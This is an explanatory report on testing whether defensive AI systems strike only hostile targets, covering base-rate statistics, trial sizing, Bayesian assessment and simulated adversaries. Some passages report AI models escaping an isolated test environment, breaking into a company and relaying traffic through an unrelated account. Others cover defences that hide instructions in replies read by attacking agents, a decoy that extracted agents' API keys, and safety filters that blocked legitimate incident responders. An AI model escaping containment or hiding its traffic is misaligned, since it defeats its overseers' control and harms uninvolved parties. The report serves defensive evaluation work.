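# How to test whether a defensive AI strikes only hostile systems when no real hostile system is available

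## What a false strike is and why the real opponent is missing from the test

In this report, a defensive AI is an AI system permitted to damage or disable other systems only if they are hostile. A hostile system is a machine, weapon or AI agent (a program that plans and carries out tasks by itself) that is attacking what the defensive AI protects, or is about to. Anything else the defensive AI may encounter is a bystander, whether friendly, neutral or civilian. Examples include an allied fighter jet, an airliner and a customer browsing a website. A strike on a bystander is a false strike. Developers have to estimate before deployment how often false strikes will happen, usually without being able to test the system against the opponent it was built to fight.

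Some writers use the term "defensive AI" more broadly. In *To defend against malicious AI*, Nouri (2025) applies it to any model that learns what normal activity looks like and then flags or contains departures from it. That includes phishing filters and fraud screening at banks. A bank can reverse a wrongly blocked payment, but testing is harder for systems whose mistakes break things or kill people.

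### Missiles, counterattacking software and a proposal

Air defence is the best documented case. Patriot, the US Army's main air and missile defence system, tracks objects by radar, sorts them into classes such as aircraft or ballistic missile, and fires interceptors at those it classes as threats. A 2005 report by the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, describes the system's operating protocol in the 2003 Iraq war as largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. That software was very different from a modern learned model, but it made the same decision in combat. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) lists cruise missiles and drones among the targets that planners expected Patriot to meet later.

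The other existing kind works inside computer networks, against AI agents that are breaking in. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) introduced Mantis, a program that hides instructions in the replies an intruding agent reads and can also act against the attacker's own systems, which is called "hack-back". In tests of *AgentTrap* (2026), a decoy on a website got attacking agents to hand over their API keys, the credentials that give a program access to a paid online service, in 18.8% of runs. Taking a key this way is a false strike if the agent belongs to a customer and has merely strayed somewhere unusual. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, counts counter-offensive techniques as part of active defence and describes the use of AI agents for active defence as being at a preliminary stage.

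Another proposal is that trusted AI could one day defend people against hostile AI. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined a "hunter/killer AI" that would spread from computer to computer, find a rogue AI and erase it. Such a tool would need strong offensive hacking skills, enough capability to beat an adaptive enemy, and reliable human control, but Vermeer doubts that an AI that capable could be reliably controlled. The idea remains speculative, but it makes the bystander problem very large because the hunter would have to enter machines whose owners have done nothing wrong.

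### Why the opponent cannot come to the test

Secrecy is the obvious obstacle to testing against a real hostile system, because armies hide their weapons and criminals do not share their tools. The attacking system can remain unidentified even after an attack. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a break-in by an autonomous agent system at the company, which hosts AI models and datasets. The defenders had the attacker's log of more than 17,000 events but still did not know which model had produced them. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) identified the intruders as its own models, which had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking ability. One was an internal-only prototype, so no outside developer could have obtained it to test a defence. Even a developer who had access might not want to run it, because it could escape again.

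Other opponents do not exist yet when the test takes place. ARTEX is an open-source framework in which several AI agents conduct an attack together. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that its maker released it in July 2026 and that financially motivated and espionage groups were using it by late August. A defence that finished its trials in June would have met ARTEX in the field about two months later without having been tested against it. Nobody has built Vermeer's rogue AI at all, and a faithful copy would be too dangerous to switch on.

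A real opponent also reacts to the defence. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Stefan Axelsson pointed out that vendors cannot keep a commercial product's detection rules secret, and that the more skilled intruders will vary their techniques to get around them. AI attackers can do this mid-attack, revising their plans as they read the target's responses, which is the behaviour *AgentTrap* was built to exploit. Even with a perfect example of today's opponent, a developer would be testing against something that changes its behaviour when it meets the defence.

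### Three rates and the formula that joins them

An encounter is one occasion on which the defensive AI must decide whether to strike something. Three quantities describe how the decisions turn out:

- The false-strike rate, *f*, is the share of encounters with bystanders that end in a strike.
- The hit rate, *h*, is the share of encounters with hostile systems that end in a strike.
- Precision is the share of all strikes that fall on hostile systems.

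People confuse the first and the last constantly. A false-strike rate of 1% does not mean that 1% of strikes are false. To get from one to the other requires a further number, *π*, the share of all encounters that are with hostile systems. Out of *N* encounters, *πN* are hostile, and *πhN* of those end in a strike. The remaining (1 − *π*)*N* are with bystanders, and (1 − *π*)*fN* of those end in a strike too. Dividing the correct strikes by all strikes, *N* cancels:

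precision = πh / (πh + (1 − π)f)

This is Bayes' theorem, and Axelsson used it to show why intrusion detectors that did well in trials did poorly in use. He imagined a small computer installation that each day writes 1,000,000 log records and suffers two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records, so 2 in every 100,000 records are hostile. If the detector has a perfect hit rate and a false-alarm rate of only 1 in 100,000, its precision is 66%, so a third of its alarms are false. If the hit rate is 70% instead, precision falls to 58%. With a perfect hit rate but a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, precision is only about 2%.

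Because bystanders so heavily outnumber intruders, precision depends far more on *f* than on *h*. Rearranging the formula gives the false-strike rate needed for a target precision. For 99% precision in Axelsson's installation, with every intrusion caught, *f* would have to be about 1 in 5 million. Overall accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is useless as a guide here because a detector that never raised an alarm would score 99.998%.

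Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the problem persisted two decades later and that there was no clear understanding of how low a "low" false-alarm rate has to be. The stakes are higher for a defensive AI than for Axelsson's detectors, whose alarms went to a security officer. The officer would lose faith in a device that was wrong half the time and start ignoring it. A system that fires on its own output has no officer to stop a strike based on a false alarm.

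### The same two errors, counted five ways

Nine of the 11 US Patriot engagements in the 2003 Iraq War were against ballistic missiles. The other two destroyed a British Tornado, which the system had classed as an anti-radiation missile (one that homes in on radar transmitters), and a US Navy F/A-18, which it had classed as a ballistic missile. Three aircrew died. Hawley puts the "fratricide rate" at 18% of engagements and calls it unacceptable.

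The Defense Science Board adds that those engagements took place amid about 41,000 coalition sorties (a sortie is one flight by one aircraft) over 30 days, with some 60 Patriot fire units deployed. It put the number of possible observations of friendly aircraft by Patriot units "in the millions", which is consistent with multiplying 41,000 sorties by 60 units to get about 2.5 million. A false-strike rate can be calculated by dividing the two false strikes by any of these totals.

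| Unit | Total in the war | Rate of false strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement by a US unit | 11 | 18% |
| Coalition sortie | about 41,000 | 0.005%, or 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible observation of a friendly aircraft | about 2.5 million, if every unit could observe every sortie | 1 in 1.2 million |
| Hour of war | 720 | 1 in 360 hours, or one every 15 days |
| Hour of operation by one fire unit | about 43,000 | 1 in 21,600 hours |

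None of these figures is wrong, but they measure different things. The 18% is one minus precision, which a commander can use to judge how far to trust a launch that has just happened. The sortie figure is closer to what a pilot wants to know before take-off, but it makes the system look safer than it is, because the 41,000 sorties must include flights that never came within reach of a Patriot battery. The hourly figure helps a planner who knows how long a deployment will last. The observation figure makes the system look safest and is probably the least informative. If the software misreads an aircraft once, it may well misread the same aircraft a moment later, so a million observations provide far fewer than a million independent chances for error.

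The ideal measure is the false-strike rate per encounter, which for Patriot would mean one fire unit deciding whether to engage one aircraft. The published figures do not include the number of encounters. Axelsson had the same difficulty, which he called the unit of analysis problem, and settled it by counting ten log records as one event. Testers have to choose some unit, and a false-strike rate means very little unless that unit is reported with it. A developer who can choose the unit after the test can improve the result by a factor of thousands without changing the system.

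The formula reproduces the war's figures if each sortie is treated, roughly, as one encounter. There were 9 hostile missiles among 41,009 objects, so *π* is about 0.00022. Patriot engaged all nine missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, so *h* is 1. With *f* at 2 in 41,000, precision is 9/11, or 82%. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and Patriot had engaged them all but still shot down the same two aircraft, precision would have been 99.8% and the fratricide rate would have seemed negligible. The Defense Science Board similarly observed that the automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks, whereas friendly aircraft in Iraq outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to 1.

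Precision depends on the war as well as on the machine, so a developer cannot promise it in advance. To reach 99% precision in the actual war, Patriot would have needed a false-strike rate of about 1 in 450,000 sorties, about 22 times lower than its actual rate. That actual rate is also based on only two false strikes, and with slightly better luck that month there would have been none.

### What needs a hostile system and what does not

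Of the three numbers that go into precision, only *h* requires an opponent to measure. The hostile share *π* is a forecast about the world in which the system will operate, so no test can measure it. Measuring *f* requires only bystanders, because a false strike by definition falls on something that is not hostile, and bystanders are available. An air force can fly its own aircraft past its own radar as often as the budget allows, and a website owner has real visitors all day.

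Roh and colleagues built a small version of such a test into their study. Their defence watches each client of a web application and, once it confirms one as an attacker, sends all that client's later requests to an isolated copy. After every run with the defence switched on, they sent a harmless crawler, a program that follows links, through the site and recorded how the defence classed it. That measurement doesn't require an attacker. Reading the defence's rules also helps identify harmless clients it might mistake for attackers. A burst of requests for missing pages makes a client "suspect", and in one configuration the twentieth request from a suspect client confirms it as an attacker. A search engine working through a list of dead links could plausibly meet both conditions.

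Lincoln Laboratory evaluated intrusion detectors for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. When the testers used attacks that were new to the detectors, hit rates fell sharply, but false-alarm rates did not rise to match. Axelsson suspected that this was because the testers had varied the attacks but not the background traffic. If so, the steady false-alarm rate was not evidence of robustness, because the detectors had not been tested on unfamiliar harmless traffic.

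The missing opponent matters to the false-strike rate partly because an attack changes what bystanders do. When Hugging Face staff began to investigate their break-in, they submitted large volumes of real attack commands to commercial AI models for analysis. The providers' safety filters could not tell an incident responder from an attacker and blocked the requests. A blocked request does little harm, but these innocent users sent the commands only because they had been attacked, and a sample of their traffic from a quiet week would not have contained them. Pilots under fire also fly differently from pilots on a training range, and some return with damaged radios.

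An opponent also alters what the sensors receive. It can jam a radar or fill the sky with decoys, so an ordinary aircraft returns a poorer signal than it did in the trial. On a network, it can make its traffic appear to come from a bystander. OpenAI found that its escaped models had used an account on an unrelated online service as a relay for outbound traffic. A counterattack on the visible source of that traffic would have hit an uninvolved company.

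The least visible effect of the missing opponent is on the choice of firing threshold. Most detectors produce a score and strike when it passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more hostile systems but also causes more false strikes, so a developer needs to know how hostile systems score to choose it well. Suppose bystander scores follow a bell curve centred on 0 and hostile scores follow one centred on 4, each with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 4 catches half the hostile systems and strikes about 3 bystanders in 100,000. If a stealthier opponent's scores centre on 3, the operators must lower the threshold to 3 to keep catching half. The false-strike rate then rises to about 135 in 100,000, more than forty times higher, even though the bystanders behave as they did before.

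Even without the real opponent, developers can estimate the false-strike rate at any threshold the operators might later choose if they record the score of every bystander in the trial, and not only whether the system would have fired. The number of bystanders limits how low a rate they can estimate.

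## Testing on real bystanders and counting how many error-free trials are needed

The developer has to set the highest acceptable false-strike rate before the trial, because that rate determines how many bystanders the trial needs.

### Setting the tolerable rate

One way to set it is to start from a required precision and solve the precision formula for the false-strike rate:

f = h × π/(1 − π) × (1 − precision)/precision

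The middle factor is the ratio of hostile systems to bystanders, which was 9 missiles to about 41,000 sorties in the 2003 Iraq war. The last factor is 1/99 for a precision of 99%, and *h* is 1 if the system hits every hostile target. That gives the 1 in 450,000 sorties already mentioned, or about 2.2 false strikes per million. With a hit rate of 70%, it would be about 1.6 per million, because at the same precision, fewer correct strikes allow fewer false ones.

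Precision is a poor target on its own, though, because it allows more false strikes as attacks get heavier. Against 900 missiles, Patriot could have shot down nine friendly aircraft in a month and still met a 99% requirement. A cap on the absolute number of false strikes avoids this problem. Suppose the operators accept at most a 10% chance of any false strike during 41,000 sorties. If *f* is the chance of a false strike on each sortie, then (1 − *f*)^41,000 must be at least 0.9, so *f* can be at most about 2.6 per million.

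This reasoning has a precedent in civil aviation, where critical flight systems must have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, translate that into a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. A developer can work out both limits and adopt the stricter one, which in the Patriot case is 2.2 per million.

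### The rule of three

Suppose the system meets *n* bystanders and strikes none of them. If its true false-strike rate is *f* and the encounters are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *f*)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of *f* at which that chance has fallen to 5%. Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05. The right-hand side is about −3, and for small *f* the logarithm on the left is about −*f*, so

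f ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. A bound of 2.2 per million requires about 1.35 million error-free encounters, or 33 times the number of coalition sorties in the 2003 war.

The 95% means that a system with an error rate above the bound would complete all the trials without an error at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that there is a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, because calculating that probability requires some starting belief about the system.

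If the system strikes one bystander, the developer finds the error rate at which the chance of at most one error is 5%. If *m* is *nf*, the expected number of errors, then e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, which gives *m* = 4.74. A similar equation covers two errors.

| False strikes in the trial | 95% upper bound | Encounters needed for a bound of 2.2 per million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 1.35 million |
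| 1 | 4.74/n | 2.14 million |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 2.84 million |

The developer has to pick a row before the trial begins. Extending a trial from 1.35 million encounters to 2.14 million after one false strike gives the system a second chance to pass. A system whose false-strike rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing the original test, 7.6% with that extension, and 9.4% with a further extension to 2.84 million.

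A zero-error test also fails many good systems. A system whose true false-strike rate is half the limit has only a 22% chance of completing 1.35 million encounters without a false strike. To have a 90% chance of passing, a system must be about 28 times better than the limit. Planning to allow one error requires another 800,000 encounters, but it raises the chance that a system ten times better than the limit will pass from 74% to 92%.

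How long it takes to collect 1.35 million encounters depends on the setting. An air force flying at its 2003 rate would need 33 months, even if every sortie gave the system one useful encounter. Axelsson's hypothetical computer installation, with a tolerable error rate of about 1 in 5 million log records, would need about 15 million harmless records, which it would produce in 15 days.

### Choosing the bystanders

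The bound holds only for the kinds of encounter the testers sampled. Littlewood and Strigini warn that test cases must be statistically representative of use, and that the same software can be much more reliable at one site than at another. The simplest way to get a representative sample is silent running, in which testers operate the system in the field and record its strike decisions without carrying them out.

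Testers still have to establish who was a bystander. An air force knows which aircraft are its own, but a website's visitors don't identify themselves as attackers or bystanders. If the testers rely on the system's judgment and exclude every client it flagged from the bystanders, the measured false-strike rate will always be zero. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, consider a similar problem with a monitor that can override a self-driving car. They fix the rule for the correct answer in advance and apply it independently of the monitor's score. They also point out that an intervention changes what happens next, so a safe outcome after braking doesn't show that braking was necessary. Similarly, if a live defence locks out a visitor, testers can't observe whether that visitor would have been harmless,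 which is another reason not to carry out the strikes during a trial.

A random sample contains few of the encounters most likely to go wrong. In air defence, these include friendly aircraft that are damaged, far from their planned route, of a type new to the system, or flying with their transponder (the radio that identifies them) off. On a network, they include security researchers' scanners, which probe other people's machines for weaknesses much as an attacker would. If 1% of encounters are hard in some such way, a random sample of 100,000 will contain about 1,000 hard cases in total, but it may not include a damaged aircraft that is also off route.

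Testers can stage more bystander encounters by asking pilots to fly past with their transponders off, or by inviting researchers to scan a protected site. Staged encounters tend to be too orderly. A pilot who switches off a transponder on request will probably still fly calmly along the agreed path, so recordings of real mishaps are more useful where they exist.

### Combining ordinary and hard cases

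Once testers have collected additional hard cases, they cannot pool them with the rest, because the test set no longer has the same mix of cases as real use. With stratified sampling, they bound the false-strike rate separately in each group and weight each bound by that group's share of real encounters.

Suppose ordinary cases make up 99% of encounters and the system makes no errors in 100,000 of them. The rule of three gives a bound of 3 in 100,000. Hard cases make up the other 1%, and the system makes no errors in 3,000 of those, for a bound of 1 in 1,000. The combined bound is

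0.99 × 0.00003 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00004

or about 4 in 100,000. This sum carries less confidence than its parts. Each bound can be wrong 5% of the time, and in the worst case the two go wrong on different occasions, so adding them guarantees only 90% confidence. To guarantee 95%, the testers can compute each bound at 97.5%, which replaces 3/*n* with 3.69/*n* and gives a total of 4.9 in 100,000.

When neither group has any errors, a joint calculation gives a tighter bound. The chance of seeing no errors in either group is about e raised to the power −(100,000*f*₁ + 3,000*f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the error rates for ordinary and hard cases. The trial therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, any pair of rates that makes the sum in brackets greater than 3. The highest overall error rate among the remaining pairs is 3 in 100,000, which occurs when all the risk is in the ordinary group.

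Even that is more than ten times the tolerable rate. At the 2003 ratio of missiles to sorties, a false-strike rate of 4 in 100,000 would mean a precision of about 85%, only slightly better than Patriot's 82%.

The extra hard cases are still useful because the developer can change the weights later without new trials. Bystanders behave differently in a conflict, and if hard cases rise to 10% of encounters, the sum of the two bounds becomes about 13 in 100,000. The weights are estimates, usually from peacetime logs, and any error in them carries over to the result.

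### What correlated trials cost

All these calculations assume that encounters are independent, but real encounters rarely are. Encounters at one site share a radar, a landscape, the local weather and often the same few aircraft on the same route, so if the system misjudges one encounter, it is more likely to misjudge the others.

Statisticians measure this tendency with the within-site correlation, ρ, which is 0 when outcomes at a site are unrelated and 1 when they are always the same. With *m* encounters at each site, *n* encounters are worth roughly

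n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Take 100,000 encounters from 50 sites, so 2,000 per site, and a correlation of 0.01. The divisor is about 21 and the evidence is worth about 4,800 independent trials. A clean result then supports a bound of about 6 in 10,000 instead of 3 in 100,000.

A correlation of 0.01 is large when errors are rare. It means that if one encounter at a site ends in a false strike, any other encounter there has about a 1% chance of ending in one too. If the overall rate is 1 in 100,000, that is a thousandfold increase. A miscalibrated radar, or an approach path that resembles an attack run, could plausibly cause a correlation of this size.

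Running the trial longer at the same sites hardly helps. As *m* grows, the equivalent number of independent encounters approaches the number of sites divided by ρ, which is 5,000 here. To match 1.35 million independent encounters at this correlation, the testers would need at least 13,500 sites, but the coalition had about 60 Patriot fire units in Iraq. Axelsson's 15 million records have the same flaw, since they would all come from one installation in one fortnight.

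The adjustment is approximate when errors are this rare, and an error-free trial can't be used to estimate ρ directly because it contains no errors to compare. The recorded scores can help, because if the bystanders that came closest to the firing threshold cluster at a few sites, errors probably would too.

Correlation between trials can also weaken the evidence from a long error-free run at a single site. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) models this correlation with a second unknown besides the failure rate, the chance that an execution fails when the previous one did. Salako and Muhammad later calculated how much confidence an assessor could justify in the worst case, given some doubt that the trials were independent. The confidence first rose with the number of error-free trials, then fell towards zero. They explain that even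 an unreliable system can run for a long time without failing if conditions stay favourable, so an error-free record eventually suggests favourable conditions more than a reliable system.

### The case against proving safety by counting

Engineers faced the same problem long before defensive AI, and many concluded that testing alone cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, which gives an average time to failure of about 10 billion hours. With 10,000 copies running around the clock, testers would wait an average of 114 years for the first failure, and one failure is far too few for a good estimate.

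Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with a Bayesian argument, in which an assessor updates a belief about the failure rate as results arrive. An assessor who starts with no knowledge and sees *t* hours of operation without failure should give even odds that the system will run for another *t* hours without failing. Even odds of surviving a billion hours therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing.

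*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applied the exact form of the rule of three to self-driving cars. American drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this would take 275 million miles without a death, or about 12.5 years for 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating their death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same fleet.

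According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, recommends probabilistic testing with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

The argument applies only partly to defensive AI. A target of 2.2 per million encounters is much less demanding than one failure per billion hours, and Butler and Finelli identified an exception that partly fits. A short laboratory test can cover centuries of use if a system receives inputs rarely in service but can process them quickly. In their example, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, but 16 days is enough if the inputs come once a month and each takes a tenth of a second to test. They doubted that this would help much in practice, because slower systems usually do more work per input and because someone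 has to check each answer.

Bystander trials are easy to check because every strike is an error. At a tenth of a second each, a computer could replay 1.35 million recorded radar tracks in about 38 hours. Collecting that many different recordings from enough different places is harder, and repeats don't help because replaying the same track through the same software normally gives the same answer. An airport defence that must keep the chance of striking an airliner below one in a billion per flight would need 3 billion error-free encounters, which is out of reach even with replayed recordings. Some methods need fewer trials because they concentrate on conditions in which errors are likely.

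### Starting from what the developer already knows

The main reply to the classic argument is that counting leaves out everything the developer knew before the trial. A Bayesian calculation can include that knowledge, but the assessor must normally specify a complete prior, which is a probability for every possible false-strike rate. When the trial produces few or no errors, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of that prior, which nobody can defend in detail.

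Conservative Bayesian inference requires less of the assessor, who states only what the evidence supports. The calculation then uses the prior least favourable to the system that is consistent with that statement. Bishop, Littlewood, Povyakalo and colleagues set out the approach in 2011 for conventional safety-critical software. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) adapted it to self-driving cars and to trials that include failures.

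In the simplest version, the assessor has confidence θ that the true rate is no higher than an engineering goal ε. The goal is stricter than the bound *p* that the trial is meant to establish. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at ε, so that the good case is only just as good as promised. It puts the remaining 1 − θ just above *p*, where a bad system is hardest to tell from a good one. After *n* clean encounters, Bayes' theorem gives

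confidence that f ≤ p = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Setting this to 95% and solving for *n* gives, very nearly,

n = ln(19(1 − θ)/θ) / (p − ε)

For the Patriot target, *p* is 2.2 per million. Let the engineering goal be 100 times stricter.

| Confidence before the trial that the system meets the goal | Error-free encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.34 million |
| 50% | 1.34 million |
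| 90% | 340,000 |
| 95% | 0 |

A strong prior cuts the trial to a quarter of the length the rule of three requires, while a weak prior makes it longer than the rule requires. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 275 million miles were needed, while the conservative method required 69 million with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%.

The last row requires no trials because the assessor was already 95% sure of something stronger than the claim. The main point of dispute is therefore where θ comes from. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety channel without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. In a defensive AI, this might be a fixed rule that blocks any strike on an aircraft giving a valid friendly reply. This rule would not protect an aircraft whose transponder has failed, so it supports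 high confidence in ordinary cases and much less in hard ones.

A developer's track record gives only limited support. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an assessor who knows only that a development method has succeeded in all *k* of its past projects should put its chance of succeeding again at (*k* + 1)/(*k* + 2). Reaching 90% takes eight earlier systems, all similar and all known to have met the same goal. A developer building one of the first defensive AIs of its kind has no such record, and Zhao and colleagues say that how to justify strong enough priors is an unsolved problem. Their method also cannot support any bound below ε, however long the trial, because the assessor never stated a belief about rates that low.

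A false strike increases the number of encounters needed by more with this method than with simple counting. After a false strike, the assessor must also state a floor, the lowest false-strike rate the system could conceivably have. In the least favourable case, a system that meets the goal has this floor rate and would almost never make a false strike, so seeing one is strong evidence that the system misses the goal. With 90% prior confidence and a floor of one in a billion, a single false strike raises the number of encounters needed from 340,000 to about 3.8 million, compared with 2.14 million under simple counting.

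If the assessor cannot justify any floor, no amount of further testing is enough. Salako and Muhammad showed this for a classifier that can make two kinds of error, false alarms and misses. An assessor permanently lost all confidence after seeing one error if they knew its kind and thought a good system might never make that kind of error. With a floor for each kind, the assessor could regain confidence, but this could take about a thousand times more clean trials than when they knew only that some error had happened. A developer who reports a combined error count may therefore look cautious but reach a far too optimistic conclusion, so developers need to count false strikes and missed attacks separately.

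The formula also assumes that encounters are independent, that the system does not change, and that trial conditions match those in actual use. Zhao and colleagues left stratified trials, with extra testing in the harder conditions, to future work. Prior knowledge can reduce the number of trials needed, but it does not make testing at 50 sites equivalent to testing at 13,500.

### Why an update partly resets the count

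A trial tests one version of the software, and an update creates a different system, even if the change was only meant to prevent the last false strike. Littlewood and Strigini note that the possible harm from a bad fix has no upper limit, because the fix may introduce a fault worse than the one it removed. They see no way to gain confidence that it hasn't except by running the new version for a long time without a failure.

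A record of steady improvement across earlier versions cannot replace error-free trials of the current one. Zhao and colleagues fitted several statistical growth models to data on 528 occasions over 51 months when Waymo's self-driving cars handed control to a human. Once corrected for past forecasting errors, the models were useful for planning road tests. But a model that extrapolates from earlier versions cannot show that the newest version is worse until that version fails.

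Throwing away all the old evidence would also be wasteful. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), by largely the same team, adds one quantity to the conservative method, the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse than the old. In its example, the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further miles. At 99% confidence it needs about 19 million, and at 80% about 170 million.

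For the 340,000 clean encounters in the Patriot example, the same formula gives about 93,000 more at 99% confidence and about 870,000 more at 80%, which exceeds the size of the original trial. Testing of the old version started from 90% confidence that it met the engineering goal, whereas testing of the new version starts only from the weaker assurance that it is probably no worse than the old one.

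Old evidence loses value when a system's surroundings change, even if its software stays the same. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) considered a car that had driven in winter and was moving to summer conditions. The assessor was 90% confident that summer was no more dangerous. Even so, 1,000 error-free winter scenarios replaced only about 120 summer ones, and further winter driving helped less and less. When a defensive AI moves from one border or company network to another, its earlier trials lose value in the same way, and there is usually less reason to think that the new place is easier.

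Bystander trials have an advantage over road tests here because the developer can run the new version on stored recordings, which takes a day or two of computing and no new flights. This works as long as the sensors have not changed and the developers did not use those recordings to build the update. A fix made in response to a particular false strike will almost certainly pass the recording of that strike, but this is little evidence that it will prevent the next one. Developers therefore need to hold back some recordings, and a held-back set is no longer an independent test once its failures have guided a fix. A developer who updates monthly and wants 1.35 million fresh encounters each time would need about 16 million recordings a year.

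## Simulating the hostile system and checking the simulation

Recordings of bystanders contain no hostile system, and nothing in a recording reacts to what the defensive AI does. To learn how the defensive AI scores hostile systems, or how bystanders look during an attack, a developer has to simulate the adversary in software. The simulated adversary can attack as often as the developer likes, and the simulator records which objects were hostile, so the developer can tell for certain which strikes were false. But the adversary can only do what its designers thought to include.

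### Building the simulation

The developer starts by writing a threat model, which states the opponent's goals, what it can do and which opponents are left out. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) gives one for an AI that defends a company network. The attacker has already broken into one public-facing machine and aims to copy data from machines further inside. At each step it can look for other machines and their weaknesses, break into one, gain administrator rights, copy data out, check whether a machine is a decoy, or wait. The threat model excludes attackers that learn from the defence and adapt, attacks on the defence's own machine learning, insiders with valid credentials, and software flaws outside four known classes. A good test result is therefore no evidence of how the defence would perform against any of these.

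The developer then turns the statement into a program with adjustable parameters. For a hostile drone, these might be its speed, height, route and radar reflection, and the chance that it imitates a friendly transponder. Du and Kiekintveld simulated two attackers that differ only in caution. Both check for decoys in the same three ways, such as comparing a server's greeting with a genuine one. The "Avoidant" attacker leaves a machine at the first suspicious sign, while the "Enticed" attacker carries on if the target is valuable enough.

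The simulation also needs bystanders and sensor noise. In one episode that Du and Kiekintveld describe, an administrator's routine health check looks exactly like an attacker scanning for targets, and a backup job connects to a server while the attacker is also connected to it. The defence can't observe directly whether a machine is compromised and instead receives alert counts and a few similar signals every five seconds. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that without simulated ordinary users, a defence may learn to stop attacks in ways that badly disrupt normal traffic.

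*A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) measured how simulated users affect false alerts on a cyber range, an isolated network for rehearsing attacks, with 37 virtual machines. With no attacker present, the average chance of a false alert was 1.7% per time step for each kind of attack step monitored. Adding simulated users who sent emails and opened files raised it to 3.3%.

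When the developer runs the defensive AI against the simulated adversary, they first need to check that the adversary really attacks. In several early rounds, Nyberg and colleagues' attack tool did almost nothing because of a fault, and they assumed that the defences were blocking it. They found the fault only when they tried a "defence" that took no action and it did very well. From then on, they ran the attack tool alone at the start of each day to confirm that it still worked.

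The last step is to compare the simulation with live trials wherever both exist.

### Scripted, sampled and trained adversaries

A scripted adversary, such as the Avoidant or Enticed attacker, follows fixed rules. Tests against it are easy to repeat, which helps when comparing two versions of a defence, but a defence tuned against one script may work only against that script.

A sampled adversary draws its behaviour at random from a range. YAWNING-TITAN, a simplified network simulator described in *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025), trains defences against such probabilistic attackers. Sampling tests more behaviours than a script and produces an average error rate. But that average depends on how often each behaviour is drawn, and the developer has to guess those frequencies for an opponent nobody has encountered.

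Developers can also train an adversary to provoke errors. To look for false strikes, they would reward the adversary whenever the defensive AI hit a bystander, and the adversary might learn to route its traffic through a customer's computer. Training can uncover tricks that no script writer would have thought of. The adversary's success rate is not the defensive AI's false-strike rate, because the adversary was trained to cause false strikes.

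The choice of adversary can even reverse the ranking of two defences. Nyberg and colleagues ran their attack tool in two settings. "Guided" kept it to the fastest route to a payroll server, while "Exploratory" let it choose targets more randomly from a wider set of actions. They scored each defence by its total cost, adding the harm from compromised machines to the disruption from machines that the defence shut down or isolated. With simulated users present, the costs were:

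| Defence | Cost against Guided | Cost against Exploratory |
|---|---|---|
| No action | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| Best trained defence | 5,812 | 8,597 |

A developer who tested only with the Guided attacker would have concluded that the network was better off undefended.

### Searching for the likeliest route to a false strike

Random simulation wastes most of its runs when failures are rare. Adaptive stress testing instead searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes the method and applies it to a system that prevents mid-air collisions.

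At each time step, the simulator draws random disturbances, such as a turn by another aircraft, from a probability model. The likelihood of a whole sequence is the product of the likelihoods of its steps, *p*(*x*₁) × *p*(*x*₂) × … × *p*(*x*ₜ). A learning algorithm chooses the disturbances and receives a reward made up of

- the logarithm of *p*(*x*) at every step;
- a fixed bonus at the end if the run finished in a failure;
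- a penalty at the end if it did not, equal to how far the run was from failing.

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihoods, so once the algorithm has found a failure, it can raise its reward only by finding a more likely one. Before then, the penalty guides it toward a failure, because the penalty is smaller for a near miss than for an uneventful run. In a test for false strikes, the failure would be a strike on a bystander, and the penalty could be the gap between the firing threshold and the highest score the bystander reached.

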